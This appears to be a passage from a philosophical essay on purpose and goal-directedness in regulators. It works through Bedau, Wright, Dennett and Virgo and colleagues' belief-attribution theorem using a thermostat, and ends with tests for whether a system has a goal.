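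Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same issue of Philosophy of Science (1950) with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that he seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. According to Nahas, they accepted the weighted roulette wheel and widened their classification to include both it and the compass needle as purposeful but passive. This made their position more consistent but much less interesting, because if a compass needle has a purpose, the word no longer distinguishes a regulator from a marble in a bowl.

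They also asked Taylor about a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. What important difference does it make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a mechanism with suitable sensors drives it? Living Control Systems' *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes the question.

In a rejoinder, Taylor gave his own account of purpose, in which the agent must desire something and believe, perhaps without ever thinking about it, that the behaviour will bring it about. This account excludes the broken clock, which had no desire to mark the new year. It also excludes the torpedo and the car's mechanism, unless someone can show that they have beliefs and desires.

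An older example supports Taylor's decision to look inside the agent. In 1918 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry described someone hunting for a pin where there is none. The hunt has a goal, but no signal can come from the missing pin, and the searcher will never reach any correlation with it. Something in the searcher has to determine what would count as finding it. A thermostat set to 20 °C in a freezing house is similar in one respect, because that temperature exists in the house only as a setting on the dial.

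### Bedau and the benefit of behaviour

Bedau thinks no definition based on behaviour alone can succeed, however complicated. He rejects Nagel's requirement of independent variables and proposes that value distinguishes goal-directed systems from a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and the governor on a steam engine benefits the people who use the engine, but the marble's return need not benefit anything.

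To test the proposal, he adds a benefit but keeps the physics the same. Imagine an animal whose organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The marble rolls exactly as before, but it now helps the animal stay upright, so the organ has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. The same happens if people use the marble and bowl to measure how stable a surface is. Being part of something larger is not enough, because a solar system could contain a similar arrangement without either the system or the arrangement having a goal.

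Bedau holds that something is good for a thing only if the thing has interests of its own, which don't depend on the value anyone else places on it. Water is good for a plant because the plant can flourish or wither whether or not anyone cares. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to last, but he denies that the water is good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests.

Bedau's proposal deals well with faults. Suppose a thermostat develops a fault and holds the room at 30 °C, correcting every departure. Its goal is now 30 °C on a purely behavioural definition, but Bedau's definition gives us a reason to call it defective, because the occupants are too hot.

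Yet some goals benefit nobody. A smoker who searches the house for cigarettes at midnight has a goal, although cigarettes are bad for him. Bedau could answer that the ability to search is good for people in general, but then a particular goal need not be beneficial. Benefit is also not enough to show that something has a goal. Gravity benefits everything that breathes by keeping the air around the Earth, but it has no goal. Bedau claims only that a lack of value is at least part of why a marble has no goal, and the examples support no stronger claim.

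On his account, a thermostat belongs to a goal-directed system only in the way the stability gauge does, because warmth is good for the occupants but the thermostat is no better off at 20 °C than at 5 °C. The philosopher Hans Jonas similarly accused cybernetics of confusing *serving* a purpose with *carrying out* a purpose.

### Four claims about a thermostat

Someone who says that a thermostat's goal is 20 °C may be making any of four claims. The most modest is that temperature is a *regulated variable*, meaning that the thermostat's responses keep it close to 20 °C. Powers's test provides the evidence for this claim, which is true of any working thermostat.

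Another claim is that keeping the temperature steady is the thermostat's *function*. UC San Diego's *Teleology and Function* sets out the philosopher Larry Wright's two-part definition. The function of *X* is *Z* if *X* is there because it does *Z*, and *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood and so helped those ancestors survive and reproduce, not because the hearts thumped. Pumping is therefore the function and the noise is a side effect, even if a doctor finds the noise useful.

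The evidence for a function is historical. For an organ, it includes comparisons between species and studies of how a trait affects reproduction. People make and install thermostats because they keep rooms at a steady temperature, so sales records and design documents would be enough to show a thermostat's function. The thermostat's history of selection depends on people's purposes, whereas natural selection produced the heart without anyone wanting blood to circulate.

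Relying on history can make it hard to say what a trait's function is now. Some cave fish have the remains of eyes, which selection once favoured for sight, and it is unclear whether sight is still their function. UC San Diego also raises the question of whether one must know a trait's evolutionary history to know its function. Cohen's example of birds' hollow bones suggests that other evidence can be enough.

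The claim may instead be that assigning the thermostat a goal helps to predict what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. The observer assumes that something has certain beliefs and desires, works out what it ought to do given them, and predicts that it will do that. For example, an observer who supposes that a woodpecker is after grubs will expect it to leave a tree where it finds none. The test is how well such predictions succeed in situations the observer has not seen before, compared with predictions from a description of the mechanism that take the same effort.

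The intentional stance is of very little use for predicting what a thermostat does. "It wants 20 °C and believes that the room is colder" predicts that the boiler will come on, but so does "its switch closes when the room is cold". Adding the goal covers no extra cases and makes prediction no easier. The stance is useful for the woodpecker because nobody could make the same predictions from its nerve cells.

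The most demanding claim is *intent*, which requires a representation of the outcome. UC San Diego describes how people can put a goal into words, and how this representation then helps determine what they do. Evidence of intent includes plans, private notes, and actions that change when the agent's beliefs change.

The thermostat's dial is a difficult case because its position corresponds to a temperature and affects what the boiler does, so perhaps it represents an outcome. Living Control Systems takes this view of a car's cruise control, in which the desired speed is the system's purpose. But the dial only sets the point at which one switch closes. Dennett noted that the same kind of controller, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The person who turned the dial can think about warmth and choose between ways to get it, but nothing in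 the controller makes its setting concern warmth, and the controller cannot use the setting to choose between actions.

These claims do not form a ladder on which each implies the ones below it.

| Case | Is the temperature regulated? | Is keeping it steady a function? | Does a goal of 20 °C help to predict? | Does it intend 20 °C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working thermostat set to 20 °C | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No |
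| The same thermostat with a broken sensor | No | Yes | No | No |
| Identical working parts that came together by chance | Yes | No | Hardly | No |
| The shared office with a cooler and a heater | Yes | No | Only until someone buys a stronger machine | No |
| A person feeding a stove too small for the room | No | The stove's, not the person's | Yes | Yes |

### The beliefs of a thermostat

Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always describe a regulator in terms of beliefs and goals. A thermostat with two states, *heat* and *idle*, shows how. In each step, heating raises the room's temperature by 1 °C and idling lowers it by 1 °C. The thermostat then reads the new temperature. It switches to *heat* at 19 °C and to *idle* at 21 °C, and at 20 °C it stays in its current state.

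| Thermostat and room now | Temperature after one step | Thermostat's next state |
|---|---|---|
| *heat*, 19 °C | 20 °C | *heat* |
| *heat*, 20 °C | 21 °C | *idle* |
| *idle*, 21 °C | 20 °C | *idle* |
| *idle*, 20 °C | 19 °C | *heat* |

The observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of thermostat and room that count as success. Suppose it contains the six combinations with a temperature from 19 to 21 °C. The thermostat is a *good regulator* if some of these combinations form a *regulating set*, a non-empty group that the system never leaves once inside. The four combinations in the table form a regulating set, because each leads to another of the four. The other two do not belong to any regulating set, because heating at 21 °C takes the room to 22 °C and idling at 19 °C takes it to 18 °C, both outside the good set.

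The observer can now attribute beliefs. Each state of the thermostat stands for the belief that the room is at one of the temperatures that occur with that state in the regulating set:

- *heat*: the room is at 19 or 20 °C, or {19, 20}
- *idle*: the room is at 20 or 21 °C, or {20, 21}

These beliefs must change as a careful reasoner's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 °C and turns on the heat can expect 20 or 21 °C. If the sensor then reads 21, the reasoner concludes that the room is at 21. The thermostat moves to *idle*, which stands for {20, 21}, a less precise belief that is consistent with the reasoner's. If the sensor reads 20, the thermostat stays in *heat*, which stands for {19, 20} and so includes the right temperature. The definition allows the beliefs to lose information, but they must include every temperature that the evidence leaves open. The thermostat also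 meets this condition when it starts in *idle*.

The observer also attributes *norms* to the thermostat. The norm in each state is that the temperature should be one that the good set allows with that state. For both states, the allowed temperatures are {19, 20, 21}. Both belief sets lie inside this set, so in either state the thermostat "believes" that the temperature meets the norm.

The theorem states that the two descriptions are equivalent. With a given good set and regulating set, the agent is a good regulator exactly when the attributed beliefs update consistently, at least one state has a belief that some condition of the room could satisfy, and every belief lies inside the corresponding norm. The proof pairs these requirements with the definition of a regulating set:

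1. The system never leaves the regulating set exactly when the beliefs update consistently.
2. The regulating set is non-empty exactly when at least one state has a non-empty set of possible temperatures.
3. The regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when every belief lies inside its norm.

In this deterministic setting, the theorem covers every good regulator, including those that Conant and Ashby excluded as unnecessarily complex. But it does this by describing the same facts in different terms. If we already know that the thermostat keeps the room between 19 and 21 °C, we learn nothing more about its insides by attributing beliefs to it, and we gain no further evidence that it has a goal.

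Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, like the plastic box that counted as a model of the weather. The theorem still assigns it an unchanging belief that the door and its surroundings are in the regulating set. They call such a model trivial and see no need to take it seriously. A detective who questions witnesses, follows up clues and rules out suspects is at the other extreme. The beliefs attributed to the detective would change with each discovery and would reflect what the detective knows. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop, since it has only two possible beliefs. Virgo and colleagues think the difference has to do with how closely an agent is intertwined with its environment, but they do not yet offer a measure of this.

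### The observer's choice

Virgo and colleagues hold that the observer supplies the good set, which the theorem does not specify. Beer similarly thought that observers impute purposes to systems. The choice of 19 to 21 °C seems natural because we know why people buy thermostats. An observer who chose "below 22 °C" or "above freezing" would find the same regulating set, the same beliefs and an equally satisfied norm. Even a heater that is stuck on and keeps a room at 30 °C is a good regulator if the observer decides that 30 °C is good.

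The observer also decides which part to call the agent. Virgo and colleagues' definitions treat the agent and its environment alike, apart from a technical difference in how they represent the two. So with small changes, one could credit the room with beliefs about the thermostat. At 19 °C the room would "believe" that the thermostat is heating, at 21 °C that it is idle, and at 20 °C that it may be doing either.

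The dynamics rule out some interpretations, so the choice is not completely free. If the good set contained only 20 °C, the small thermostat would fail, since it always moves on to 19 or 21. Virgo and colleagues therefore say that the patterns that allow an interpretation are real, although the interpretation depends partly on the observer.

Bedau rejects the idea that goals depend on an observer's interest. Some organisms will probably never be discovered, and he finds it implausible that they lack goals for that reason. Wanting a marble to return to the bottom of its bowl also does not give the marble a goal. Virgo and colleagues mention that the observer's role can be reduced by defining the good set as the states in which the system still exists. This would suit an organism, which has to keep feeding and repairing itself, and it comes close to Bedau's view that organisms have interests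 of their own. It gives the wrong answer for a thermostat, because a thermostat continues to exist when the room is cold.

People easily forget that an interpretation of this kind began as a choice. At the seventh Macy conference on cybernetics, the physiologist Ralph Gerard complained that the group had started in an "as if" spirit and then begun saying much the same things in an "is" idiom. Nahas quotes this as a warning about the whole analogy between organisms and machines.

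### Tests for a goal

Steady behaviour fits many good sets, so an investigator who suspects a goal has to change the circumstances, for example by blocking the usual means, and see what else the system does. If someone disconnects the boiler, the thermostat keeps closing its switch and does nothing else. A person who wants a warm room will look for a blocked valve, light a fire or borrow a heater, much as Romanian families changed their methods under the abortion ban. In a 1930 experiment, the psychologist D. A. Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a flooded maze. When he added a floor so that they could walk, they still took the correct route, although they needed quite different movements. This is hard to explain if the rats had learned only a sequence of strokes.

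A second means to the same end is not evidence of a goal if somebody built it in. An emergency heater that starts at 15 °C is just another regulator. Perry thought it made sense to speak of means and ends only where an animal had learned an action by trying several and keeping the one that worked. This is a better test, though a machine can meet something like it. In the late 1940s Ashby built the homeostat, a set of four linked units meant to keep their needles near the centre. When a needle strayed too far, a switch changed that unit's connections to another setting from a random list, and kept doing so until the needles settled. If Ashby reversed a connection, the machine could often find an arrangement that worked again. It searched for new means, but only among the settings on its list and only after a needle had strayed too far.

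An investigator can therefore also check whether a system acts before any deviation occurs. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrasted an amoeba, which follows a moving source, with a cat, which runs to where the mouse is going to be. Acting early shows that a system uses information about the future, but it doesn't require a goal. A reflex is enough for Conant and Ashby's cow, and some heating controllers start the boiler when an outdoor sensor gets cold.

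A harder version of the test makes the warning misleading. Suppose an investigator packs ice around the outdoor sensor on a mild day. The controller turns up the heating and makes the house too hot, and it will keep responding to the reading this way however badly the response turns out. A person who reads the same sensor will also be fooled at first, but uses the reading as a reason to expect cold, and so will ignore it on learning about the ice. A controller that learned to discount its sensor's readings after several such errors would fall somewhere between the two.

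The last test is whether the system *revises its target for reasons*. A change of target is not enough, since a programmable thermostat lowers its set point at eleven every night, and chemical signals raise the temperature that the body defends during a fever. Better evidence is a target that changes with information about whether it is worth pursuing. Someone may turn the heating down after reading that gas prices have doubled and turn it up again on learning that the report was wrong, though neither piece of news affects the temperature directly. Similarly, the polio foundation's leaders took up birth defects once a vaccine had made their old target largely pointless. Virgo and colleagues' theorem cannot be used for this test because it requires only the attributed beliefs to be consistent, not the norms.

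Physicians and philosophers who criticized cybernetics made a similar point about living things in general. Georges Canguilhem argued that an organism can establish new set points when its surroundings change, as well as return to its old ones. Nahas finds a related idea in Gilbert Simondon, who saw a stable internal state as something the organism uses and sometimes abandons, rather than as its goal. Neither showed that organisms in general revise their targets for reasons, since a body that settles at a new level after an illness may be adapting without weighing any reasons.

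Failing these tests is weaker evidence against a goal than passing them is for one. People may want a warm room but know only one way to heat it. Jonas discussed a pilot who keeps to a course under orders and compared him to a robot. Such a pilot might refuse to reconsider the destination, but he still represents it and steers in order to get there.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

A system can partly pass each test. It can find few or many alternative means, act a short or long way ahead, and have a target that few or many kinds of information can change. This gives some support to the view that goals differ from regulation only in degree. In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, Dennett imagined adding more sensors and more ways of heating the house to a simple thermostat. With each addition, fewer other things in the world fit the description of what the system does, until it makes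 sense to say that its states concern a particular house. He held that there is no magic moment at which a real representation appears.

The chasing car makes the same view attractive, because on an open road a human driver and a good mechanism may steer identically. But if the driver is told that the man in front is his brother, he will probably brake, while the mechanism will keep going unless its designers provided for such a message. A defender of the view can reply that the designers could provide for this message and many others, so this difference too is a matter of how much they build in.

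That reply is partly right, but how well a system regulates does not determine how far it has a goal. Raising a thermostat's loop gain from 9 to 99 makes the room temperature ten times steadier but brings the thermostat no closer to having a goal. A patient with purpose tremor controls a glass very badly but still has the goal of drinking from it. If having a goal is a matter of degree, the degree depends on flexibility about means, foresight and responsiveness to reasons.

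Bedau would also deny that the scale is enough. He thinks a goal-directed system differs in kind from one that merely behaves like it, because the behaviour either has value for something or has none. Jonas likewise traced purpose to the fact that an organism must keep acting to continue existing. On their accounts, there is a better case for attributing a goal to a bacterium that swims towards sugar than to the most elaborate heating controller, although the controller may find more ways to reach its target and predict further ahead. On Dennett's account, the case could be better for the controller. No experiment on either of them would settle this, because the two sides can agree on everything the bacterium and the controller will do and still disagree about whether a system can have a goal if nothing is good or bad for it.
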